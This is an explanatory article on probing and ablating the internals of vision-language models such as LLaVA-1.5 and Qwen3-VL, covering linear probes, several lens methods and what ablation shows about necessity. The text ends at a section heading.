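# Probing and editing the internals of vision-language models

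## What a vision-language model is, and in what sense it is opaque

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use them to caption photographs, read scanned pages and answer questions about pictures. In most of the models whose internals researchers have studied, an image network turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a small adapter converts these into a form that a large language model can take as input. The language model then processes them together with the input text.

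Several developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, record every intermediate result while it answers a question, and change any number in it. But a complete list of those numbers does not explain the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such answers from the numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Many of the field's methods come from work on text-only language models, and some are harder to apply to models that also process images.

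### One image and one question

Suppose we give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a cat asleep on a bed and ask, "What is on the bed?" Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built this model largely from existing parts in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*.

Software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. The patches go into a vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses the image encoder from CLIP, a contrastive model, which means that its image network and text network were trained together so that a picture and its matching caption receive similar vectors. CLIP can score how well a caption fits a picture but cannot write captions. Every patch exchanges information with every other patch over the encoder's 24 layers, so the vector for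 a patch of fur also reflects the bed around it. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

The language model works with longer vectors, of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version, and the adapter bridges the difference. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the adapter was a single matrix $W$ that multiplied the encoder's output $Z_v$:

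$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network. Each vector that leaves the adapter is a visual token.

The 576 visual tokens are then placed before the question's tokens, and the whole sequence enters the language backbone, a 32-layer language model called Vicuna. The backbone holds more than 95% of the model's parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Information in the backbone flows only from earlier positions to later ones. Since the question comes after the image, it cannot change what the backbone computes at the visual positions. The states over the cat are the same whether the user asks about the bed or the wallpaper. The model can therefore select what is relevant to the question only at the text positions.

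### Inside the language backbone

At each position the backbone keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for these vectors after layer $\ell-1$, the next layer updates them in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is its second part. The equations omit normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues also omit it, because for any fixed input it does little more than reweight the terms.

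The attention module consists of attention heads working side by side, and a head copies information from some positions to others. For each position $t$ it computes a query vector, and for each position $t'$ up to and including $t$ a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights $A_{t,t'}$ that add up to one, and writes a weighted mix of the values into the residual stream at $t$:

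$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'} \, W_V h_{t'}$$

The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head reads from a position, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result. A head with large attention weights from the last word of the question to the visual tokens covering the cat would carry information from those tokens to the last word's position, where the model forms its answer.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to shorten it again. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the entries of the long middle vector.

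After the final layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, which is that token's score as the next piece of text. The model then exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities. If the logit of "cat" exceeds that of "dog" by 2, the model gives "cat" about 7.4 times the probability of "dog".

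Every layer adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the input and everything that heads and MLPs have written. We can therefore ask how much a single head contributed to the logit of "cat". But the terms of the sum are not independent. A head in layer 20 computes its output from what the previous 19 layers wrote, so removing an early term changes many later ones.

LLaVA-1.5 remains in use largely because it is simple. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears most often in the research of 2025 and 2026. It is the primary model in *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026), *Gaze Heads* (2026) and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). The model's backbone has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 in total.

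| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP | SigLIP-2 |
| Adapter | two-layer network | two-layer network that merges 2 × 2 patch vectors into one token |
| Visual tokens per image | 576 | varies with the image |
| Layers in the backbone | 32 | 36 |
| Numbers per residual-stream vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Where image information enters | at the input | at the input and at some later layers |

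The last row matters for experiments. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepStack, a mechanism that takes features from several layers of the vision encoder and feeds them into corresponding layers of the backbone. Overwriting the visual tokens at the input removes the backbone's access to the image in LLaVA-1.5, but in Qwen3-VL the features added at later layers remain. Four query heads in Qwen3-VL also share each set of keys and values, so altering a key affects all four.

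Both are small models. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters, and what researchers find in the 8-billion version need not hold there.

### Three things people call opacity

A system is opaque, in the sense used here, when all its parts are visible but do not, as they stand, explain its behaviour. People also call AI systems opaque when the developer keeps the weights private. This definition excludes that sense, because an outsider who can only send pictures to a company's server and read the replies cannot see the parts. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper about simulations in astronomy, distinguishes restricted access from the complexity of the computation itself, which affects all users equally. Publishing the weights removes the restriction on access but leaves the complexity, which the company's own engineers are no better placed to deal with than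 anyone else.

If each number in a vision-language model had a meaning, the model's size would add little difficulty beyond extra computation. A person reading the published weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B at one per second, without sleeping, would need more than 220 years. Processing one photograph produces about 75 million more numbers across the backbone's 32 layers, counting only the visual positions. But computers search and add up larger tables than this every day.

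The individual numbers often have no such meaning. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and changing it affects the behaviour connected with each. They report that many neurons respond this way to concepts that seem unrelated to a human. The coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because no operation in the model singles them out. One could rotate the axes of that space, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get the same answers from a model in which every coordinate held a different number. Coordinate 1,000 may therefore not stand for anything. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space that each stand for one concept, but finding them takes work. This problem is separate from the model's size, since small networks can have it too.

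The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time exactly when that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. It is *essentially* opaque to that person exactly when their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

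Much depends on what counts as "relevant". In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds that step too trivial to count. All the backbone's weights may take part in producing "cat", but someone who wants to know why the answer was "cat" and not "dog" may need only a small part of them, or a higher-level description that doesn't mention individual weights. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. Physicists already had those concepts from elsewhere, but researchers studying neural networks have to find the equivalent concepts as they go.

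Humphreys thought that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations. He also held that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity between model and application would disappear. Interpretability research relies on a similar possibility, that a trained network is opaque now but has a shorter description. The definition of opacity allows for this possibility, but only experiments can show whether it is likely.

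A model can also be opaque in how training produced its weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this learning opacity and distinguishes it from prediction opacity, which concerns the outputs of the finished network. Probing and editing a finished model address prediction opacity.

### What would count as an explanation

An investigator can learn to predict when a model will answer "cat" by testing it on many photographs and generalising from the results, without examining its weights. Such predictions are useful, but the tests may not reveal what the model relies on. A model that relies on the pixels and a model that relies on the fact that cats often lie on beds will agree on most photographs of cats on beds. Only unusual photographs distinguish them, and a finite test may not include the right ones. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural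 tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

Localisation is the claim that a fact or function resides in a particular part of the model. For example, the visual tokens over the cat might encode its identity, or a few heads in the middle layers might pass that information to the answer. Such claims are easy to overstate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the questions involved. An internal state may contain information that the model does not use. If changing a component changes the answer, the component is causally relevant, but its role may still be unknown. A list of components and their roles does not show how the components depend on one another.

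An account of the mechanism would answer the last two questions too. It would identify the operations, describe the inputs and outputs of each, and show how together they produce "cat" for this picture and "dog" for another. The main advantage of such an account is that its predictions can fail in specific ways. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation a component performs and derive from it which quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same.

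An experiment on mice illustrates the gap between a location and a mechanism. The mice had to remember a planned movement for a short delay, and neural activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted and then recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher who silenced only one half and watched the eventual movement might have concluded that the area had little to do with planning.

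### What images add to the difficulty

Each text token enters the backbone as a row of a fixed table, so anyone can look up which piece of text it represents. Visual tokens are not in the table. The adapter that produces them was trained to help the backbone give good answers, which did not require any visual token to match a word. The token for a patch showing a cat is not close to the vector for "cat", and Neo and colleagues note that the adapter's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

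*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that visual tokens are much richer in meaning than text tokens when they enter the language model. This is plausible, because a text token starts as an entry in a lookup table, while a visual token has already passed through an encoder. But some of what visual tokens contain has no natural word. Kitano and colleagues ran 740 photographs through three models and applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits a set of vectors into independent directions. Some directions responded to an object category, such as zebras or broccoli. Others responded to a position in the picture, such as the upper left, whatever the picture showed there. They also found directions for colour, but give only examples of these and no count. A method that translates every internal state into a vocabulary item is badly suited to directions that represent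 position.

Objects also don't correspond one-to-one with tokens. Neo and colleagues selected photographs with an object that covered roughly 2 to 4% of the image, and found that the object took up 12.6 visual tokens on average, or 33.4 with the tokens immediately around it. Researchers studying where LLaVA-1.5 represents an object must therefore decide whether to include the surrounding tokens, which can nearly triple the number under study. A single token can also cover several objects. *ResVision* (2026) examined a newer Qwen encoder in which each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and found that the grid splits patterns across tokens and that counting gets worse once there are more objects than tokens.

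What a visual token represents varies between models. Among the seven models in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA represents an image with 576 tokens, InternVL with 256 and Mistral with 81. Another, Gemma 4 12B Unified, has no vision encoder and feeds 280 image tokens to the language model through a single linear projection.

The third difficulty is changing only one thing about an image. Many experiments on language models need two inputs that differ in a single respect. This is fairly easy with text. If "Paris" is replaced with "Rome" and both names take up the same number of tokens, the two runs match position by position. Photographs have no equivalent swap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, an overview of methods, lists two substitutes, adding random noise to the image and editing it to change one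 concept, for instance from a cat to a dog. For text, researchers often prefer swapping words to adding noise because noise disrupts the model's internals, and noise in images presumably does the same. The edited picture looks more natural, but a dog has a different outline from a cat and covers different patches, so the two inputs differ in more than the species.

Neo and colleagues found that models sometimes name an object from its surroundings even after noise has covered it. They therefore kept only photographs in which the model recognised the object at first but failed to once it was masked. After they also filtered for simple scenes, 4,318 images remained. The masking test makes their experiments cleaner, but it also means that their results describe only cases in which the surroundings were not enough to identify the object.

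### Reading and intervening, for one run or for good

The methods for studying these models differ in whether they change the model's computation. Reading leaves the computation and the model's answer unchanged. It means recording internal states during an ordinary run and working out what they contain. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a state, while a lens translates a state into words. Reading can establish only that information is available. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that an object's category could be decoded from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

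Intervening means changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers can remove a component's contribution, replace a state with one from a run on another image (activation patching), or shift a state in a chosen direction. If the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", the output depends on the part that was changed. Even an accurate probe cannot show this dependence, because it only reads the model's states.

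Interventions also differ in how long they last. A change to an internal state lasts only for the run in which it is made, while a weight edit changes the model's parameters and applies to every later input. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches only internal states and never changes a weight. As a check, the experimenters ran their procedure with no patch applied, and it reproduced the model's ordinary scores for the answer letters to within 0.00007.

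A temporary change to a model's activations and a permanent edit to its weights can have the same effect on a single input. Setting one head's output to zero while the model processes the cat photograph gives exactly the same answer as setting that head's output matrix $W_O$ to zero in the stored weights. On the next photograph, the head works again after the temporary change but is still disabled after the weight edit. A temporary change therefore needs checking only on the inputs where someone applies it. A weight edit also needs testing on unrelated inputs, because an edit that turns "cat" into "dog" as intended may also have altered answers about horses, road signs or arithmetic.

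## Reading what a model represents: probes and lenses

While LLaVA-1.5 answers "cat", a researcher can save the vector at every layer and position, then search these vectors for information about the picture. Finding it can support three different claims. The information is *decodable* if some procedure outside the model can recover it from the vectors. The model *represents* the information if the vectors vary with the property itself over a wide range of inputs, not just with something correlated with it in the test images. The model *uses* the information if its answer depends on it.

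A powerful enough classifier can decode from raw pixels anything a person can see in a photograph. Decoding a property from a model's activations therefore reveals little by itself about what the model has computed, so researchers mostly use weak classifiers.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe has a single layer of weights. To build one, a researcher records the states $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ for many labelled images, then adjusts a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ until the prediction

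$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,(W h_{\ell,t} + b)_y$$

matches the label as often as possible. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the state space and belongs to one label. The probe measures how far the state extends along each direction, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest total. Because it does so little computation of its own, high accuracy suggests that the model has already put the information into a simple form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be there in a nonlinear form or spread over several positions.

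Even a weak classifier can succeed for the wrong reason. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and trained probes to report facts such as the colour of node A. In pilot runs, the probe reached 100% accuracy on some patches by reporting the patch's own colour, without detecting whether the node there was A. This showed that the patch's colour was decodable, but not that the model represented it as the colour of node A. The researchers then added an equal number of diagrams that had no node A, labelled "absent", so that the probe had to detect whether A was there before it could name a colour.

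Probes also need held-out data. A state of 4,096 numbers gives a linear classifier enough freedom to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, even a random one, so a probe should be judged only by its accuracy on new examples. These should also differ from the training examples in a way that exposes memorisation. Yoshida and colleagues trained on random layouts and tested on layouts the probe had never seen. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the coordinates of a point in a scatter plot. In training, each of the eight horizontal values appeared with only six of the eight vertical ones. The test used the 16 missing combinations, so a probe that had memorised each location separately would have failed.

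To show that text influences a state, researchers have to run the same images through the model with control prompts, which contain words but not the instruction under study. Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, so probing it can produce plausible findings. Comparing the two models shows how much of the probe's accuracy is due to training.

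### Four ways to turn a state into words

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. A lens gives an open-ended description, usually a ranked list of words.

The logit lens, from 2020, is the simplest lens. It multiplies the residual-stream vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as the model normally does only after the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Each row of $W_U$ is the stored vector for one vocabulary token. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one, which is roughly true only near the end of the network.

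The logit lens also tends to return text that might come next instead of what the visual token shows. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to an image of printed text. For the visual token of the word "couch", the lens returned "es" and "potato", as in "couches" and "couch potato".

Their own method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context. They ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 vectors per vocabulary token and layer. To read a visual token, LatentLens compares its vector with every stored one by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) and returns the closest matches with the phrases they came from. A match can come from a different layer than the visual token. For a patch of a church tower, one match was "clocks"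 in "stone tower with gold clocks".

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, relies on cause and effect instead of similarity. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change in the state at position $t$ alters the state after the last layer, $L$, at that position and every later one, $s$. They then averaged the result over positions and over a thousand prompts, $x$:

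$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read a state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over prompts helps separate this general tendency from effects specific to one prompt. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it can return only concepts that fit in one token.

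An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer. Krojer and colleagues tried it on visual tokens in four models, and it did worse than the plain logit lens in three of them.

Decoder-as-a-Probe also uses a Jacobian, but for one chosen question. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, begin with a prompt $\pi$ such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and a handful of images with the object outlined. For each image they compute how the state that produces the answer responds to small changes in the visual tokens on the object. The average over images is a matrix $J_\pi$. For a new object, they average its visual tokens into one vector $\hat{v}$ and subtract the mean $\hat{v}_0$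 of the earlier objects. The score of each possible answer $k$, with stored vector $w_k$, is then

$$z_k = w_k^\top J_\pi(\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0)$$

A different question gives a different matrix, so the same visual tokens can yield "yellow" for colour and "metal" for material.

A full linear approximation would include a constant term for the average answer. De Senneville and colleagues drop it because it outweighed the evidence from the image. In one case it made "blue" 33 times as likely as "red" whatever the object looked like. Without it, however, the method could answer a question about colour with "taxi". They therefore use the constant only to shortlist plausible words, 200 for attributes such as colour and 5,000 for object names. The method still only roughly approximates the model. On open questions, its first choice matched the model's next token in 28 to 38% of cases, and its first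 five choices included that token in 52 to 65%.

### How the choice of lens changes the verdict

Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens against the logit lens and the embedding lens, which compares a state with the table of vectors for input tokens. They built nine models by joining each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) to each of three vision encoders and training only the adapter, and added six published models. For each layer they sampled 100 image patches and showed GPT-5 the picture, the outlined patch and the lens's five best words. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word related to the image. The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 84%.

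With the embedding lens, under 20% of visual tokens were interpretable in the models based on Qwen2, against 34 to 62% in those based on OLMo. With LatentLens, 60 to 85% were interpretable at every layer in nearly all of the nine models, with only small differences between models. Anyone relying on the embedding lens would have concluded that Qwen2 receives images in a mostly meaningless form. Across all 15 models, an average of 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

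The gap probably arose because visual tokens entering the language model most resembled the states that text reaches in the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This also helps explain why the adapter's output means nothing when decoded through the vocabulary, as Neo and colleagues remarked. The vocabulary was a poor reference for vectors that had already passed through a whole encoder.

LatentLens also had a fault. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, at first scored only 33 to 35% for interpretability. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled each dimension, interpretability in these two models and in Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across layers. This was the second time in the study that states had looked opaque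 because of the method used to read them.

High percentages can also come from the method itself, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns something and the judge accepted loose matches. About 65% of the interpretable words named something visible in the patch, while 19% were only loosely related and 16% described another part of the picture. After 100 steps of adapter training in one model, about 12% of visual tokens counted as interpretable, compared with 71% at the end. This is only a partial version of the untrained-model control, because the encoder and the language model were already fully trained. In another test, an adapter trained only to help answer "top" or "bottom" scored 34 points lower than one trained on captions, and the words that still passed were generic ones like "upper" and "background". Visual tokens therefore seem to become interpretable through training on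 language. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether what the lens shows affects the model's answers.

### When the states hold more than the answer

Probes have repeatedly recovered information that the model gets wrong in its answer. In the clearest case, Tartaglini and colleagues asked three models to list the coordinates of every point in a scatter plot. LLaMA-3.2 was right 91% of the time on the simplest plots and about 20% on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision peaked at 60% and also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed close to perfect. Yet linear probes on the vision encoders of all three models recovered the coordinates with 100% accuracy, on combinations absent from training. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply once the information entered the language model and did not recover.

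*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values that later text positions use to read the image. In one test, the model had to choose which of two pictures shared the art style of a third, and it answered 53.8% of the questions correctly. The researchers then averaged the cached values for each picture and chose the option with the higher cosine similarity to the third. This method was right where the model was wrong on 33.3% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 6.0%, so the method was right about 81% of the time. The corresponding gaps were smaller on two other tasks, at 18.5% for judging visual similarity and 7.5% for matching points between pictures.

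These numbers show that the cache separates art styles well, but not that the model already contained the answer but failed to output it. The researchers averaged the values and compared the pictures themselves, and the language model may have no mechanism for doing either.

The evidence from diagrams is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-VL-8B named the colour of node A correctly in 95.5% of cases but gave the direction of an arrow correctly in only 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Yoshida and colleagues report that direction was still decodable, but they count a probe as successful when it beats chance, and they score each layer by its best position in the image. On 200 test images, a probe that guessed between two directions would usually score within a few points of 50% at any one position, but the best of several hundred positions could reach about 60% by luck. In their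 appendix, they list arrow direction among the properties that linear probes capture poorly. The probes worked well for node colour and shape, but the model also answered questions about those properties well.

### When the question comes before the image

Some newer models, unlike LLaVA-1.5, accept text before the image, so a question can affect the hidden states at the image tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) uses this order to test whether a question changes how a model encodes the image that follows.

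Researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B simple pictures of three coloured shapes after questions such as "What shape is above the green square?" They then used a linear probe to predict, from the model's states over a shape, whether the question asked for that shape. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. They repeated the test with three control prompts: an empty one, a description of all the shapes in the picture, and a description of three shapes that were not in it. Accuracy with all three stayed at chance in every layer. The result with the empty prompt shows that the probe could not predict the label from the pictures alone, as it could have if the right shape were always on the same side. The results with the two descriptions show that mentioning shapes was not enough, and that the model had to receive a question.

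The wording also affected how strongly the states encoded particular properties. An instruction to focus on shape moved the states further along the direction for each object's shape, with little change for colour. The reverse was true for an instruction to focus on colour.

Liu and colleagues had found a related but mostly small effect. When a caption preceded the image, a score for locating described objects rose from 64.8 to 65.3. The largest gain came on motorway scenes at night, where a sentence stating the time and setting raised a segmentation score from 63.4 to 68.2. The score was 63.2 with an irrelevant sentence about a breakfast table and 62.1 with a false description, so the gain depended on the content of the text. A probe result for an image region may therefore hold only for the prompt used when the states were recorded.

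### From decodable to used

Several of these studies also changed the states they had read, which tests directly whether the model uses what a probe finds. De Senneville and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3-VL-4B by how often each picked an object's correct name from four options. They also measured how often shifting the visual tokens along a method's direction for another name made the model answer with that name.

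| Method | Picks the correct name | Changes the model's answer to the target name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 86.8% | 9.7% |
| Class averages | 84.0% | 21.3% |
| Embedding lens | 61.4% | 4.7% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 78.7% | 43.8% |

The probe was more accurate than the model itself, which scored 82.3%, but the probe's directions had little influence on the model's output. The model does use object identity, since it names most objects correctly. The probe had found a direction that separates the classes, but the language model relies mostly on something else. A direction that works well for reading object identity may also work poorly for editing it, because a probe's weights have to cancel out everything else that varies between images.

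Yoshida and colleagues took the positions where their probes beat chance, replaced the states there with an average state, and compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. At the input to the language model, replacing the probes' positions lowered accuracy by 52 points more than replacing random ones on node shape, and by 29 points more on arrow colour. Just before the last layer, it lowered accuracy no more than random replacement did, although the probes could still decode the same properties there about as well as at the input. Presumably, the text positions have already copied the information they need by that depth, and what remains at the image positions no longer affects the answer. The test was uninformative for arrow direction because the model's accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall further.

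The result on question wording passes a stricter test, which gives good evidence that the model uses what the probe detected. Song and colleagues computed the average difference between an object's states when the question asked for that object and when it did not. They added this vector to the wrong object, subtracted it from the right one, or did both, depending on the task. This changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and almost all yes/no and spatial questions, while random vectors of the same size did worse. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others and also worked on photographs.

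A model may also use a concept that does not appear in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions. Claude must have been sensitive to the required part of speech in both cases.

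Even a result about decodability can narrow down where a failure occurs. A wrong coordinate looks the same whether the encoder never registered the point or the language model failed to read it out. Probes can tell these cases apart, and researchers use the same comparison when a model reports objects that are not in the image. For the scatter plots, perfect probe accuracy in the encoder rules out the possibility that the encoder failed to register the points. Tartaglini and colleagues also tested this diagnosis by giving the models the correct coordinates as text. Performance on most of the basic tasks improved substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, which suggests that reading out the coordinates was a larger problem than the arithmetic that followed. Probes are less conclusive inside the language model, where a drop in linear accuracy could mean that the information is lost or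 that it has taken a nonlinear form.

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for arrows in diagrams. Probes for properties of the connections stayed close to chance throughout Qwen3-VL's vision encoder, so the model's errors about direction may well begin with the encoder failing to capture it.

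## Removing parts: what ablation shows about necessity

In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and runs the model again. Unlike a probe, this can show that the model's answer depends on the component. The strength of the evidence depends on what replaces the contribution, which other abilities the researcher tests, and whether the rest of the model compensates.

### Three ways to remove a part

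Later layers need a vector at every position, so a researcher cannot simply leave a gap. Something has to replace the component's output $a(x)$ on image $x$. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many images, and resample ablation uses its output on some other image $x'$:

$$\tilde{a}_{\text{zero}} = 0 \qquad \tilde{a}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i) \qquad \tilde{a}_{\text{resample}} = a(x')$$

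Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of "cat" on photographs of cats, 2.6 on photographs of dogs, and 2.7 on average over a mixed collection. If we count only this direct contribution, zero ablation on a cat photograph lowers the logit by 3.0, mean ablation by 0.3, and resampling from a dog photograph by 0.4. Most of the head's contribution is a constant that does not depend on the picture. Zero ablation removes this constant along with the information, so the head looks ten times as important as it does under mean ablation.

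Mean ablation can set a component to a value it never normally takes. For example, if a neuron always outputs either 0 or 10, its average might be 5. Resampling avoids this for any single component, but it brings in information about the other image, so the result depends on which image the researcher picked, and researchers need to average over many images. All three methods can also put the model as a whole into a state it never normally enters.

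### From a deficit to a function

If the model fails at a task after we remove a component, that component was necessary for the task on the inputs tested, given what replaced it and the rest of the model as it stands. The failure does not show that the component performs the task or stores the relevant knowledge, because damage anywhere between the picture and the answer can prevent the model from producing the word "cat".

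Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty with patients who have brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A patient who can no longer read but still recognises faces may have lost something that only reading requires, or reading may be the harder task and so the first to suffer from general damage. A double dissociation also requires a second patient, with different damage, who reads well but cannot recognise faces. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, so the two abilities must depend on at least partly different things.

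Those different things need not be separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 work in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged small neural networks to different degrees and obtained crossed deficits, although the networks had no separate module for each ability. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence against a single general cause, but weaker evidence about how the system is divided.

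### Removing an object's visual tokens

The simplest ablation in a vision-language model removes part of the input. Neo and colleagues used mean ablation on the visual tokens entering LLaVA-1.5's language backbone, replacing chosen tokens with an average visual token computed from 50,000 photographs. They used the 4,318 filtered images described earlier, in which the model could not identify the object from its surroundings alone.

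They measured the damage with three tests. They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether it still mentioned the object, asked it whether the object was in the image, and asked it questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 hand-picked images. Every percentage below is the share of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct responses that became wrong. The token counts are averages for the first two tests.

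| Visual tokens replaced | Number | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and directly around it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Chosen at random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| With unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

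The paper's caption describes a lower percentage as a greater impact, but the column headings and text make sense only if higher percentages mean more damage.

The effect of replacing tokens depends on their location. Replacing about 33 tokens on and around the object removed 72% of correct mentions, against 2% for 40 random tokens. Replacing the tokens that the gradient method selected, based on their estimated influence on the answer "Yes", had less effect than replacing those on and around the object. As the last row shows, replacing a few background tokens whose vectors are very large had little effect. Some vision encoders store information about the whole image in such tokens, but this result suggests that the model does not rely on them much.

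The large difference between the first two rows shows that some information about the object is held outside the patches that cover it. The encoder exchanges information between patches, so neighbouring tokens can carry enough for the model to name the object. Some of that information may be context, such as the pillow around a cat's head. The random tokens were scattered, whereas the object's tokens form a block, so replacing an equally large block elsewhere in the picture would have been a closer control.

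The sample also seems to be much smaller than 4,318. All the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes/no answers are multiples of 1/39 or, in the random rows, 1/41, which suggests that they come from about 40 images. The main contrast would be roughly 28 of 39 against 1 of 41, which is still far too large to be chance, but a gap of a few points between two rows means little. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, supports the main result. Its yes/no percentages fit a sample of 488, and it lost 86% of correct answers when the object and its surroundings were ablated, but none when 40 random tokens were.

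The experiment shows where the backbone needs information about the object to arrive, but not which heads and MLPs turn that information into a word. To find those, researchers have to remove parts of the network itself.

### Disabling units that respond to written words

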